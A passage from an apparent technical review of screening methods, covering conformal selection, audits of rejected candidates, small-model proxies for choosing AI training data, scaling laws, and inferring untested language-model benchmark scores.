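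margin = *t* × √((*S*₁² + *S*₂²) / *n*) − $10,000

Here *S*₁ and *S*₂ are the standard deviations of the two policies' profits, and *n* is the number of runs of each policy. The multiplier *t* increases with the number of policies and the confidence required. If the result is negative, the margin is zero. With standard deviations of $30,000 and 95% confidence overall, the margin is about $47,000 after 10 runs and $12,000 after 40.

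The engineers then simulate the remaining policies more times and choose the one with the highest average. If the best policy is at least $10,000 better than the rest, they have at least a 95% chance of choosing it. Barry Nelson and colleagues developed the method in *Simple Procedures for Selecting the Best Simulated System* to save computing. The second round of runs is typically much larger than the first, so dropping weak policies early saves a lot of it.

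Goldsman and Nelson warn that the method performs much worse if the runs of a policy aren't independent. It also protects only against random variation between runs, so more runs won't correct a simulation that misrepresents the warehouse.

Methods for screening by prediction instead use a *calibration set*, a group of candidates with both estimates and test results. Wang, Joachims and Gomez Rodriguez (2022), in *Improving Screening Processes via Calibrated Subset Selection*, aim for a shortlist with enough good candidates. To find an average of *k* good ones in each pool of *m*, their method uses the strictest cut-off at which:

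share of the calibration set that is good and passes ≥ *k*/*m* + √(ln(2/α) / 2*n*)

The last term is a safety margin, where *n* is the size of the calibration set and α is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. Wang and colleagues tested the method on US census records, treating employed people as the good candidates. Each pool of 100 had about 20 of them, and the researchers wanted to find an average of 5 with 90% confidence. With 10,000 calibration records, the margin is 1.2 percentage points, so the method uses a target of 6.2 instead of 5. It met the original target of 5 in more than 90% of runs, while three common methods without a guarantee fell short. When the researchers made the predictions worse, the shortlists grew longer but still had enough good candidates.

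Keeping five of 20 good candidates is a recall of only 25%, which is fine for someone who needs a few good ones. The guarantee also holds on average over many pools, so any one shortlist may have fewer than five. Wang and colleagues prove that even perfectly calibrated probabilities, where 30% of the candidates given a 30% chance are good, can't in general guarantee enough good candidates in every pool.

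When good candidates are rare, the margin becomes a serious problem. If 1% of candidates are good, guaranteeing that the shortlist contains even half of the good ones would take a calibration set of about 60,000, because with a smaller set the margin alone is more than half of that 1%.

*Conformal selection* limits the share of failures on the shortlist. Jin and Candès (2022), in *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values*, show why ordinary prediction intervals don't do this. They used a deep learning model to look for molecules active against HIV in a dataset where 3% were active. At 90% confidence, the model either classified a molecule as active or left it undecided. About 90% of its results were correct, counting undecided ones as correct, but about 80% of the molecules it classified as active were inactive. Out of 1,000 molecules, it classified roughly 100 as active when only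 about 30 were, so at least 70 of those classifications had to be wrong. Even at 99% confidence, more than 35% of the selected molecules were inactive.

Conformal selection first gives each new molecule a *p-value*. In the version that Jin and Candès recommend for yes-or-no outcomes, this is roughly:

p-value = (1 + number of inactive calibration molecules with a higher score) / (size of the calibration set + 1)

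A small p-value means that few inactive molecules score so well. To keep the expected share of failures below 10%, the chemist sorts the *m* new molecules from smallest p-value to largest and finds the largest *k* for which the *k*th p-value is at most 0.1 × *k*/*m*. The first *k* molecules form the shortlist. For example, 50 molecules out of 1,000 can pass if all their p-values are at most 0.005. At that level, at most about 5 failures would be expected to pass by chance, which is 10% of 50.

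Conformal selection limits false acceptances, but an empty shortlist would also meet that limit. *Revamping Conformal Selection With Optimal Power* (2025) argues that the method is likely to miss many good candidates because its p-values are conservative, and it proposes a more powerful version.

Jin and Candès point out that reversing the outcomes limits the share of good candidates among the rejects instead. They suggest this for hiring and for medical screens that clear low-risk patients. This limit can also be weak when good candidates are rare. If 1% of the list is good, a screen could reject the whole list and only 1% of the rejects would be good.

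| Method | What it limits or guarantees | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal guard band | Share of all candidates that are good but dropped | Recall, if good candidates are rare |
| Cut-off from a random sample of good candidates | Recall | The number of tests |
| Screening in Goldsman and Nelson | Chance of losing the best design | Errors in the simulation itself |
| Method of Wang and colleagues | Average number of good candidates on the shortlist | How many others the screen loses |
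| Conformal selection | Share of failures on the shortlist | How many good candidates the screen loses |
| Conformal selection with outcomes reversed | Share of good candidates among the rejects | Recall, if good candidates are rare |

The conformal guarantees require new candidates to resemble the calibration set, as if both had been drawn at random from the same pool. The method of Wang and colleagues makes a similar assumption. A chemist can meet this requirement by testing a random sample of a library and then screening the rest. The guarantee no longer applies if the calibration molecules were tested because they looked promising, or if the new library contains an unfamiliar chemical family. This is a severe limitation for screening, since the goal is often to find something new.

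An engineer may also want a reliable range for each shortlisted candidate. An ordinary 90% interval doesn't provide this, as the HIV example shows. *Confidence on the Focal* (2024) develops conformal intervals that keep their stated coverage for the selected candidates.

### Ranking language models with fewer votes

AI developers can save on evaluation by stopping each comparison as soon as the evidence is strong enough. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues, 2026) applies this to rankings based on people's choices between two models' answers to the same prompt.

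In a simple version of their test, each model starts with a score of 1. Every vote multiplies the preferred model's score by 1.5 and the other's by 0.5. Voting stops when either score reaches 20, which happens if the first eight votes all go to the same model. If people don't prefer a model, its score has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, so the researchers can check after every vote without raising the error rate above 5%.

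A sorting algorithm chooses which models to compare, so most pairs never need a test. The method also accepts a higher risk of error for pairs that would take many votes to separate, particularly when the models are nearly equal. The researchers tried it on three existing preference datasets. They measured agreement as the average share of preferences that match the ranking, on which a random order would score 50%.

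| Collection | Models | Share of votes used | Agreement | Agreement using all votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 46 | 9.7% | 61.0% | 62.6% |
| PPE | 19 | 21.8% | 59.3% | 59.8% |
| UltraFeedback | 17 | 6.8% | 74.7% | 75.0% |

These are large savings for a small loss of quality. Most of the savings come from sorting and early stopping, since a version with the same error limit for every pair used only 12–30% of the votes. The method also has a language model pick prompts that should separate the two models quickly, but these prompts needed fewer votes than random ones in only 57–59% of trials. In PPE, the tests found the right winner only about 86% of the time, and Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to having fewer than 100 votes for each pair.

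The method ranks models without dropping any, but a developer could use it to eliminate the lowest-ranked ones. The error limits would then give some protection against an unlucky run of votes, but none against votes that measure the wrong thing, for example if people prefer a confident wrong answer to a correct one.

### Auditing the rejects

An *audit of rejects* applies the costly test to a random sample of dropped candidates. It can find false rejections that nobody expected, because it doesn't depend on the predictor or on any model of the predictor's errors.

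A small audit will often find none. If a share π of the rejects is good, the chance of finding none in a sample of *n* is (1 − π)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest share that is still plausible, and *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives the exact limit:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

This approximation is called the *rule of three*. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend it to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication in a sample of more than 30 patients.

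| Random rejects tested, none good | Upper limit (95% confidence) | Possible losses among 10,000 rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

If an audit of 300 rejects finds no good candidates, there could still be 100 among 10,000 rejects. If it finds one, the upper limit rises from 1% to about 1.6%.

Losing 100 good candidates matters more when the screen kept few good ones. Lawyers call the share of relevant documents among the unread ones *elusion*, and Lewis and colleagues distinguish it from recall. In the earlier example, the screen kept 79 good candidates and lost 21 among 7,333 rejects. An audit of 300 rejects would have about a 42% chance of finding none of the 21. If it found none, the upper limit on losses would be about 73, so the engineer could say only that recall is probably above 52%, although it is actually 79%.

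Legal reviewers have sometimes used a standard sample size without asking what it can detect. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" on 2,399 documents, which is enough to estimate elusion, the share of unread documents that are relevant, to within 2 percentage points with 95% confidence. That margin is for the worst case, an elusion of 50%. If none of the 2,399 are relevant, the upper limit on elusion is about 0.12%. Whether that is low enough depends on how many relevant documents the review found.

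An overall audit can also miss a problem in one family of candidates. If a chemical family makes up 2% of the rejects, a sample of 300 will include only about six of its members. Even if none of those six is good, almost 40% of the family could be. An engineer who suspects that the estimates for a family share an error should audit that family separately.

Repeating an audit until it passes weakens the guarantee. Lewis and colleagues describe reviewers who test a sample of unread documents, resume reading if any are relevant, and later audit a new sample. Suppose 1% of the rejects are good and the extra reading between audits barely changes that share. Each audit of 300 rejects has about a 5% chance of finding no good ones, so the chance that at least one of ten audits passes is about 40%. The team would then report with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the rejects are good, even though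 repeated auditing had about a 40% chance of producing this false report.

The upper limit is close to the highest plausible share of good rejects, so treating it as the likely share can mislead an engineer. With nothing found in 300 tests, the limit is 1%. A 1% chance of a success worth $2,000,000 is worth $20,000, exactly the cost of a test, which would make testing all the rejects seem reasonable. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that such bounds may backfire in decisions and say it is "better to be candid than conservative", which means using everything known about the rate. In the example, the normal model had already put the share of good rejects at about 0.3%. A clean audit would lower that slightly, so testing another reject would gain less than $6,000 on average and cost $20,000.

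## Can small experiments choose which AI models to train?

Small experiments are useful for shortlisting training recipes but unreliable for picking the best one. In the largest test so far, results from small models ranked about 80% of recipe pairs correctly. Under the normal model, a screen with that accuracy includes the best of 25 recipes in a shortlist of five about 87% of the time, but ranks it first only about 43% of the time.

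### Testing recipes on small models

A language model learns by predicting the next *token* (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. Developers must decide which sources to include, how strictly to filter them and how many duplicates to remove. Each set of choices is a *data recipe*. A full training run may cost millions of dollars, so developers usually train a small model on each recipe and use the best recipe for the full run. The small model is a *proxy*, a cheap measurement that predicts the result of a costly one.

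Developers don't normally train full-size models on the recipes they reject, so false rejections stay hidden. Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, point out that earlier work had mostly checked such decisions by training one large model on the chosen recipe and finding that it did well. To check every rejected recipe as well, they trained models on 25 recipes at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), with three runs for each combination. This took about 820,000 hours on H100 chips.

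The true ranking of the recipes comes from the 1-billion-parameter models' average score on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. *Decision accuracy* is the share of recipe pairs that the small models put in the same order as the true ranking does. With 25 recipes there are 300 pairs, and guessing would get half of them right.

Experiments with 150-million-parameter models ordered about 80% of recipe pairs correctly, leaving about 60 in the wrong order. Each of these models takes about 2% of the compute of a full run, so testing all 25 recipes takes about half the compute of one full run. Accuracy rises by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase in compute, but it differs greatly between benchmarks.

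| Benchmark | How well small models predict the better recipe |
|---|---|
| ARC Easy (school science) | Well, with about 100,000 times less compute than a full run |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | Poorly at first, then better above a certain amount of compute |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | Poorly at every size |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | Barely better than chance until the models are full-size |
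| HumanEval and MBPP (programming) | Near chance from scores, about 80% from probabilities |
| Two mathematics benchmarks | Near chance from either |

The programming result shows how much the choice of estimate matters. A small model fails almost every programming problem, so its score gives no information about the recipe. The probability it gives to the correct answer still varies between recipes, and this probability predicts which recipe will score higher at full size.

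Magnusson and colleagues explain the differences partly by how much the recipes' scores vary compared with the noise between repeated runs. In the same way, a formula for boiling points worked well on a whole database but did much worse on a shortlist of similar solvents.

### From pairs to a shortlist

Decision accuracy converts directly into the correlation coefficient *r* if estimates and true values follow the bivariate normal model:

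*r* = sin(π × (decision accuracy − 0.5))

An accuracy of 80% corresponds to an *r* of about 0.81. We can use *r* to calculate how often the best of 25 recipes is ranked first or among the top five. The figures below are approximate.

| Pairs in the right order | *r* | Best recipe ranked first | Best recipe in the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.71 | 33% | 77% |
| 80% | 0.81 | 43% | 87% |
| 85% | 0.89 | 55% | 95% |

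A developer who ranks 25 recipes using 150-million-parameter proxies and then fully trains the top five uses about as much compute as five and a half full runs, compared with 25 for fully training every recipe. Fully training only the top-ranked recipe takes the compute of about one and a half runs, but more than half the time another recipe on the list was better.

The calculation assumes independent errors, which is doubtful here because many of the 25 recipes are variants of the same few collections. It also doesn't measure how much performance is lost by excluding the best recipe, which is very little when several recipes are nearly tied.

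### When the small-scale loser wins

Some wrong decisions come from noise, and more runs would fix them. Others come from *crossovers*, where one recipe is better for small models and another is better for large ones. These are possible because a model's *loss*, its average error in predicting the next token, usually falls with compute *C* along a curve called a *scaling law*:

loss = *E* + *A* / *C*^α

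*E* is the floor that the loss approaches with unlimited compute, and *A* and α determine how far above the floor the model is and how quickly it comes down. Here are two invented recipes with an α of 0.3, so that each tenfold increase in compute roughly halves the distance to the floor:

| Compute | Recipe A (*E* = 2.0, *A* = 1.6) | Recipe B (*E* = 2.2, *A* = 1.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 3.4 |
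| 10 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 2.4 | 2.5 |

An experiment at the smallest size picks B however many times it is repeated, but A is better at 100 units.

One way to account for crossovers is to train several small models on each recipe, fit a curve and compare the extrapolated results. Magnusson and colleagues tried eight versions of this, and none made better decisions than ranking the recipes at a single small size for the same compute. Most versions predicted loss from compute, then benchmark scores from loss. The result suggests that crossovers are not common enough to ruin a simple ranking, although the team often saw the measured curves cross and could not easily tell true crossovers from noise.

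Crossovers can also result from how developers train the small models. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) criticise DataDecide for using the same training settings for every recipe, because developers tune a full run's settings to the data they have chosen. The most important setting is the *learning rate*, which controls how much the model changes at each training step. In one of their experiments, a popular web collection beat a more strictly deduplicated version of itself, but a slightly higher learning rate reversed the result.

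Their remedy is to train the small models with a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual. For a single step of training with learning rate η, the change in loss is approximately:

change in loss ≈ −η × (how well the data match the test text) + η² × (an effect of curvature)

When η is tiny, the second term almost vanishes and the ranking depends on the data. The small models are worse, but this doesn't matter because nobody will use them. Wang and colleagues tested this on 23 recipes in more than 20,000 training runs, tuning each large model separately. The correlation coefficient between small-model and large-model ranks was below 0.75 with the usual learning rates and above 0.92 with tiny ones. In the normal model, these figures correspond to ordering about 78% and 88% of pairs correctly.

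They also measured how much worse the best recipe on the shortlist was than the best recipe overall. With the usual learning rate and a short list, this gap could exceed 0.25 in loss, more than the difference between the two recipes at any point in the invented example. Tiny learning rates consistently made it smaller. However, the tests only covered models with up to 1 billion parameters, trained on each piece of text once.

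### Reading an expert's solution

In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) found an estimate that takes much less compute, and tested it on the DataDecide models. They give a small model a solution written by a stronger model and check how well the small model predicts each token, instead of asking it to answer a question. Their best measure is the share of tokens that were among the small model's five most likely guesses, with more weight on common tokens. A model that can't solve a problem may still be able to predict the tokens in a stronger model's solution, and some recipes make it better at this than others.

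With proxies of 4 to 90 million parameters, the method got more than 85% of pairs right using about a hundred-thousandth of a full run's compute. Ranking small models by their benchmark scores took more than a tenth of a full run's compute to do as well. Testing all 25 recipes at the smallest size would take about 0.03% of the compute of one full run, so compute would no longer be a reason to leave a recipe out of the first screen.

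That accuracy is probably somewhat overstated. Patel and colleagues tried 80 measures and reported the best one after seeing the true ranking, which is another case of the optimizer's curse. They estimated this effect in a separate experiment on ranking finished models. A single measure chosen with all the answers available had an average rank correlation coefficient of 0.62, while one chosen on some benchmarks and tested on others averaged 0.54. The best measure also differed between tasks, so a developer can't simply reuse the winner from DataDecide.

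The recipe test covered only multiple-choice questions. Patel and colleagues did not show that the method can choose training data for difficult reasoning, and they did not test it on long documents or on models that act as agents. Developers of large models now care a great deal about all three.

### Does benchmark performance scale predictably?

Small experiments are less useful for choosing which models to train if small models' results don't predict how large models perform. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reexamined 46 benchmark tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18, or 39%. On the others, performance got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, was too noisy, or showed no trend.

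They also found that the apparent winner can depend on how researchers measure loss. For one question-answering benchmark, the RedPajama collection looked better than C4 when they measured loss on web text, but worse when they used code. Some trends also differed between studies. Performance on CommonsenseQA followed a clean curve in DataDecide but rose and fell in the earlier study, which used fewer answer choices.

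Researchers at Apple replied that benchmark accuracy can be predicted directly from compute, without first predicting the loss. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, use this law, where *Q* is accuracy after correcting for lucky guesses:

−ln *Q* = *A* / *C*^α

For example, if each tenfold increase in compute halves the right-hand side, accuracy rises from 50% to 71% and then to 84%. The researchers fitted the law to smaller runs and predicted scores on twelve benchmarks for models with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error was 2 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on school mathematics problems.

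This is good evidence that a developer can forecast the score of a larger model trained in the same way, but much weaker evidence that such forecasts can help choose between recipes. The researchers used only two data mixtures, and an error of 2 points could reverse the order of two similar recipes. Their main forecasts left out runs that scored within 5 points of guessing, as very small models often do. The 6.7-fold jump is also short compared with those in DataDecide, where the full runs used about 50 times as much compute as the 150-million-parameter models and about 80,000 times as much as the smallest ones.

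The other reply came from a group that included two of the original sceptics. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, argue that small models do follow scaling laws for loss, but that poor tuning hides them. When they tried 4 combinations of training settings at each size, they saw no law. With 64 it was visible, and with 256 it was accurate. Small models need this much tuning because few settings suit them. Only 7.9% of random settings came close to the best result at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Such a search is practical because, by their calculation, one run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as 65,536 runs with 4 million.

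Even so, they warn against choosing whichever model has the best extrapolated loss. Far from the data, the prediction depends mostly on the floor *E*, and their estimates of *E* varied widely between samples of runs. They compared two ways of arranging a network's layers, and one was better at every size where the curves were reliable. The curves predicted that the other would eventually overtake it at sizes they had not tested if each arrangement could have its own floor, but never if both had the same floor. Even with hundreds of runs, they could not determine which assumption was right.

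Better tuning does not solve the problem of choosing training data either. Lower loss reliably means greater ability only when the training data stay the same, so Lourie and colleagues recommend their method for improving a model's design and say that choosing data probably needs other techniques. The best evidence on data recipes therefore comes from direct tests such as DataDecide, which cover only models of up to a billion parameters.

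### Stopping the worst runs early

Developers can also test recipes or settings on the full-size model and stop the weaker runs partway. *Successive halving* does this in rounds. With 16 candidates, the developer trains each for a sixteenth of a full run and drops the worse half, then trains the remaining eight up to an eighth of a run and drops half again. This continues until one candidate is left to finish its run. The total training is equivalent to three full runs instead of 16.

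This is a screen by partial measurement. The estimate comes from the candidate itself, so it extrapolates from early training to late training rather than from a small model to a large one. It loses candidates that learn slowly at first but finish well. A candidate with a low learning rate is a common example, because it often improves more slowly at first but reaches a lower final loss. If it falls into the worse half at the first cut, its later advantage is never recorded.

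Each extra cut in a multi-stage screen is another chance to lose the best candidate, although a run that is ahead at one cut will often still be ahead at the next. Making the first cut later protects slow starters but takes a lot of compute, because every candidate is still running. In this example, moving the first cut from one-sixteenth of the way through a run to one-eighth adds the compute of half a full run.

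DataDecide found that partly trained models predicted the best data recipe as well as fully trained smaller models that had used the same compute. Early stopping is riskier for comparing training settings, because developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, and a run stopped halfway hasn't had that benefit.

Forecasting the rest of the curve could help if the forecasts are accurate enough. Patel and colleagues used the first 80,000 steps of a 7-billion-parameter model's training to predict its benchmark scores at 1.4 million steps. The typical error was 2.4 percentage points with their measure and about twice that with loss or compute alone. But their measure was the most accurate on only five of the ten benchmarks, and on one it was off by almost 7 points, an error easily large enough to lead someone to stop the wrong run.

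### Can a language model predict which idea will work?

Screening would take the least compute if it rejected ideas before anyone trained a model to test them. For *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of competing methods from conference papers and asked language models which method in each pair had won on more benchmarks. GPT-4.1 scored about 52%, close to guessing, even with a tool for finding related papers. After training on 6,000 older pairs, it scored 77% on 1,585 newer ones.

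On 45 pairs about language processing, the trained system got 64.4% right, while the majority vote of five experts got 48.9%. The difference is only seven pairs, which is weak evidence that the system is better than experts. The experts' score is stronger evidence that the task is hard, because most of them had published on the topic they were judging.

The training and test pairs came from published papers. Ideas that fail completely rarely get published, but a screen for new ideas would have to recognise them. The system's accuracy was lower, at 63.6%, on a small set of unpublished projects, some of which an AI had proposed. A follow-up, *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), reports that small models trained for the task can match or beat leading general-purpose models, but its experiments don't measure how well they would shortlist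 ideas in practice.

Judging AI safety research is harder still, partly because there is often no score to predict. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two safety proposals an experienced researcher preferred. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' labels on 60% of 92 pairs. The authors estimate that other experts would agree with the labels on 77%.

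Baig and colleagues tested 19 models on 92 pairs. A model that guessed would usually get between about 40% and 60% right, and if all 19 had guessed, there would still have been about a 40% chance that the best would reach 60%. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it was allowed to reason for longer, which suggests that its score wasn't only luck, but the scores of all the other models were consistent with guessing.

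The labels are also researchers' opinions rather than experimental results. Before discussing the proposals, the researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time. Baig and colleagues raised agreement to 77% by keeping only judgments that a researcher felt strongly about after discussion, and only pairs whose scores differed by at least 2 points out of 5. A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal and that the models could not search the web, so both may have done worse than they could.

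In the normal model, a judge who gets 60% of pairs right would put the best of 25 proposals in its top five about 40% of the time, compared with 20% for a random choice. That might help a team decide which proposals to read first, but a team that discarded the other 20 unread would lose the best one about 60% of the time. The team would probably lose it even more often in practice, because the 92 pairs were chosen to have a clear winner and most pairs of proposals don't.

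## Can untested benchmark scores be inferred from measured ones?

Untested benchmark scores can often be inferred from measured ones to within about five points out of 100. That is accurate enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but not to reliably identify the best of several similar models. The estimates are least reliable for a new model that is stronger than every model tested before it.

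Developers want to infer scores because evaluations can cost thousands of dollars and take several days. They now report scores on 40 or more benchmarks when they release a leading model, and run the same benchmarks many times during training to compare versions. They can save money by skipping whole benchmarks and predicting their scores from others, or by running only a few questions from each benchmark and estimating the full score.

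### Filling in a table of models and benchmarks

Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, tried the first approach. They collected published scores in a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They merged near-duplicates, because one version of a model's scores would reveal another's. They then dropped models with fewer than 15 scores and benchmarks with fewer than 8. This left 84 models, 133 benchmarks and 2,604 scores, which filled 23.3% of the cells.

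Their program, BenchPress, fills the other cells by matrix completion, the method that chemists used for the table of solutes and solvents. It first stretches the scale by turning each percentage score *s* into:

log(*s* / (100 − *s*))

On this scale, going from 90% to 96% is as large a step as going from 50% to 73%. BenchPress then rescales each benchmark so that its known scores have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The next step fits this equation to the known cells:

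predicted score = model's average + (*a*₁ × *b*₁) + (*a*₂ × *b*₂)

Here the *a*'s are the model's two hidden numbers and the *b*'s are the benchmark's. A penalty on large values keeps them from fitting noise. The full equation also has a term for each benchmark's average, but the rescaling has made that zero. Finally, the program reverses the rescaling and the stretching to get a percentage.

For example, suppose a model's average is 0.8, its hidden numbers are 0.5 and −0.2, and the benchmark's are 0.6 and 0.5. The prediction is 0.8 + (0.5 × 0.6) + (−0.2 × 0.5) = 1.0, or one standard deviation above the benchmark's average. If that average corresponds to 50% and the standard deviation is 1 on the stretched scale, the predicted score is 73%.

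Zeng and Papailiopoulos also looked for the main patterns in the completed table. The first appears to be general ability. All 133 benchmarks contribute to it in the same direction, and it ranks the models much as their average scores do. The second separates kinds of task, with long documents and programming at one end and competition mathematics and web research at the other. It places the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet above GPT-5.5, so it doesn't follow overall strength. It may partly reflect how much each developer trained its models on each kind of task.

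Two factors also gave the lowest error when the researchers predicted hidden scores. In blocks of the table with no empty cells, two factors explained more than 90% of the variation. This is weaker evidence because the blocks are small: one has 13 benchmarks but only six models, and six models can differ from their average in at most five independent ways.

To test the program, the researchers hid half of each model's known scores and predicted them from the rest of the table. The median error was 4.6 points, compared with about 10 for predicting each benchmark's average. Some of the 4.6 is probably noise that no method could remove, because running the same benchmark with different software can change a score by more than 5 points. On an updated table from August 2026, with 129 models and 253 benchmarks, the median error was 4.4 points.

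A language model can also predict untested scores. Given the scores of five similar models, GPT-5.5 had a median error of 3.5 points when it was also given the names of the models and benchmarks, and 4.7 points when it was not. The names may have helped it recall published scores, which would not exist for a new model.

### Why a small error can still spoil a shortlist

The results look very different depending on the measure:

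| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Median error | 4.6 points |
| Width of the 90% interval | 27 points |
| Pairs of models in the right order, all pairs | 83.8% |
| Pairs of models in the right order, at least 5 points apart | 92.1% |
| Share of the true top 10% in the predicted top 10% | 72.4% |
| Share of the true top 20% in the predicted top 20% | 79.3% |

The first two figures describe the same errors. Half of the predictions are within 4.6 points, but a conformal interval has to cover nine out of ten. If the errors followed a bell curve with the same median error, the interval would be about 22 points wide. The actual width is 27 points, so large errors are somewhat more common than a bell curve would predict. A model with a predicted score of 60% could plausibly score anywhere from about 46% to 74%.

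The 92.1% is high because most pairs are easy. About 77% of the pairs are at least five points apart, including many that match a leading model with a small or old one. The two percentages for pairs imply that BenchPress ordered only about 56% of the closer pairs correctly, hardly better than tossing a coin. (This is approximate, because the published figures are medians across benchmarks.)

A shortlist depends heavily on ordering those close pairs correctly. The average benchmark in the table has about 20 known scores, so its top 10% is about two models, and the models most likely to displace them rank just below. In the bivariate normal model, ordering 83.8% of pairs correctly corresponds to an *r* of about 0.87. A predicted top 10% would then contain about 65% of the true top 10%.

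The measured figure of 72.4% is probably higher partly because Zeng and Papailiopoulos kept the known scores in each leaderboard and predicted only the hidden ones. A top model with a known score therefore stays on the shortlist unless the program overestimates one of its rivals. A developer choosing which of 20 new models to run on an expensive benchmark has no known scores for them on that benchmark, and should expect to miss more of the best ones. The figures for pairs benefit in a similar way, because a pair counted even if only one of its two scores was hidden.

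A looser cut-off recovers most of the losses. Under the normal model with an *r* of 0.87, running the benchmark on the top 20% by prediction would catch about 88% of the true top 10%. Running it on the top 30% would catch about 96% and still avoid 70% of the runs.

### Predicting the scores of a new model

In the main test, BenchPress could use the scores of later models to predict those of earlier ones. Zeng and Papailiopoulos therefore also tested it on 27 models released between January and November 2025, from DeepSeek-R1 to GPT-5.1. They predicted each model's scores using only the scores of models released before it, plus one, five or ten of its own scores, chosen at random.

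| Known scores of the new model | Reported median error | Approximate median error on the unknown scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.2 | 9.5 |
| 5 | 4.8 | 6.0 |
| 10 | 2.6 | 4.6 |

The reported errors are too low because the researchers counted each known score as a prediction with zero error. The typical model in this test had 34 scores, so with ten known, 29% of its counted predictions were certain to have zero error. The last column removes this effect for such a model, assuming the errors follow a bell curve. Ten known scores still give a smaller error than five, but they don't halve it.

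The effect also explains why a model with fewer scores could have a lower reported error. With ten known scores, the error was 0.5 points for Grok 3 Beta, which had 21 scores in total, and 5.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had 79. Almost half of Grok's scores were already known, so its lower error doesn't necessarily mean it was more predictable.

The test also left out any benchmark that BenchPress could not predict from the earlier models' scores. Developers may most want to know about a benchmark that first appears alongside a new model, but the table has no older scores for it.

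Choosing which scores to measure also helps. The researchers searched for the five benchmarks that best predict the rest, and found a set with a median error of 3.9 points across all the models in the table. It consists of two collections of expert-level questions (GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam), a broad knowledge test (MMLU-Pro), a programming-contest rating and a set of abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-1). Five cheaper benchmarks did almost as well, with a median error of 4.5 points. Both figures again count the measured scores as perfect, and the researchers chose and tested each set on the same table, so errors on new models are likely to be larger.

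### When a prediction deserves trust

To find out what makes a score predictable, Zeng and Papailiopoulos removed parts of the table and measured how much the prediction errors grew. Predictions were better when the table had many scores for both the model and the benchmark. It also helped if the table included a benchmark whose scores closely followed those of the missing one, a model with a very similar profile, and recently released models. Including other benchmarks on the same subject or other models from the same company made no clear difference.

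Scores were easier to predict for reasoning models and high-scoring models than for others. They were also easier to predict on benchmarks where all models score about the same, but on those benchmarks even a small error can reverse the ranking.

The researchers also trained a small neural network to estimate the error in each prediction before anyone runs the benchmark. The network uses the amount of data in the table and the extent to which prediction methods disagree. The median error was 1.8 points among the 20% of predictions it rated most reliable, and 3.1 points among the top 60%. A developer could skip the benchmarks with reliable predictions and run the rest. But the network is trained on the same table, so it may not detect when a new model is unlike all the others.

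Safety scores may be especially hard to infer. The median correlation coefficient between a benchmark and its closest match among the others was 0.97. The lowest was 0.62, for a suite of safety tests whose closest match was HumanEval, a programming benchmark. The safety suite was also among the five benchmarks least related to the general-ability factor.

Even 0.62 could be a coincidence. The researchers required each pair of benchmarks to have at least five models in common. With only five, about one in four unrelated benchmarks would show a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, and the search covered dozens of possible matches. Small overlaps can produce much stronger false matches. The researchers warn about a correlation of 0.99 in the table between a test of office work and a test of web research, which is based on five leading models.

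This is only one safety suite, so it can't establish that all safety scores are unpredictable. But it does mean a developer can't assume BenchPress's typical error of 4.6 points applies to safety. A model's ability in mathematics or programming may be a poor predictor of how it responds to a harmful request.

### Running only fifty questions

A developer who doesn't want to skip a benchmark can run part of it. The simplest method is to choose 50 questions at random and report the share that the model answers correctly. More complex methods also use other models' answers to the whole benchmark to try to get a better estimate from the same 50 questions.

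Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, with results from at least 84 models on each. They gave each method full results for some models and at most 50 answers from each of the others. In one test they split the models at random, so the new models resembled the known ones. In the other, the known models were the worst half and the new models were the top 30%. The table gives average errors in percentage points for some of the methods:

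| Method | New models similar to known ones | New models stronger than known ones |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average of a random sample | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Regression on a random sample | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Regression on the best of 10,000 random samples | 2.7 | 12.8 |
| GP-IRT, an earlier leading method | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Bias-corrected estimator | 3.3 | 4.0 |

The regression fits a weight for each of the 50 questions and uses a model's answers to predict its score on the whole benchmark. Among similar models, it reduced the prediction error by an average of 37%. Searching through 10,000 samples for the best questions improved the predictions only slightly.

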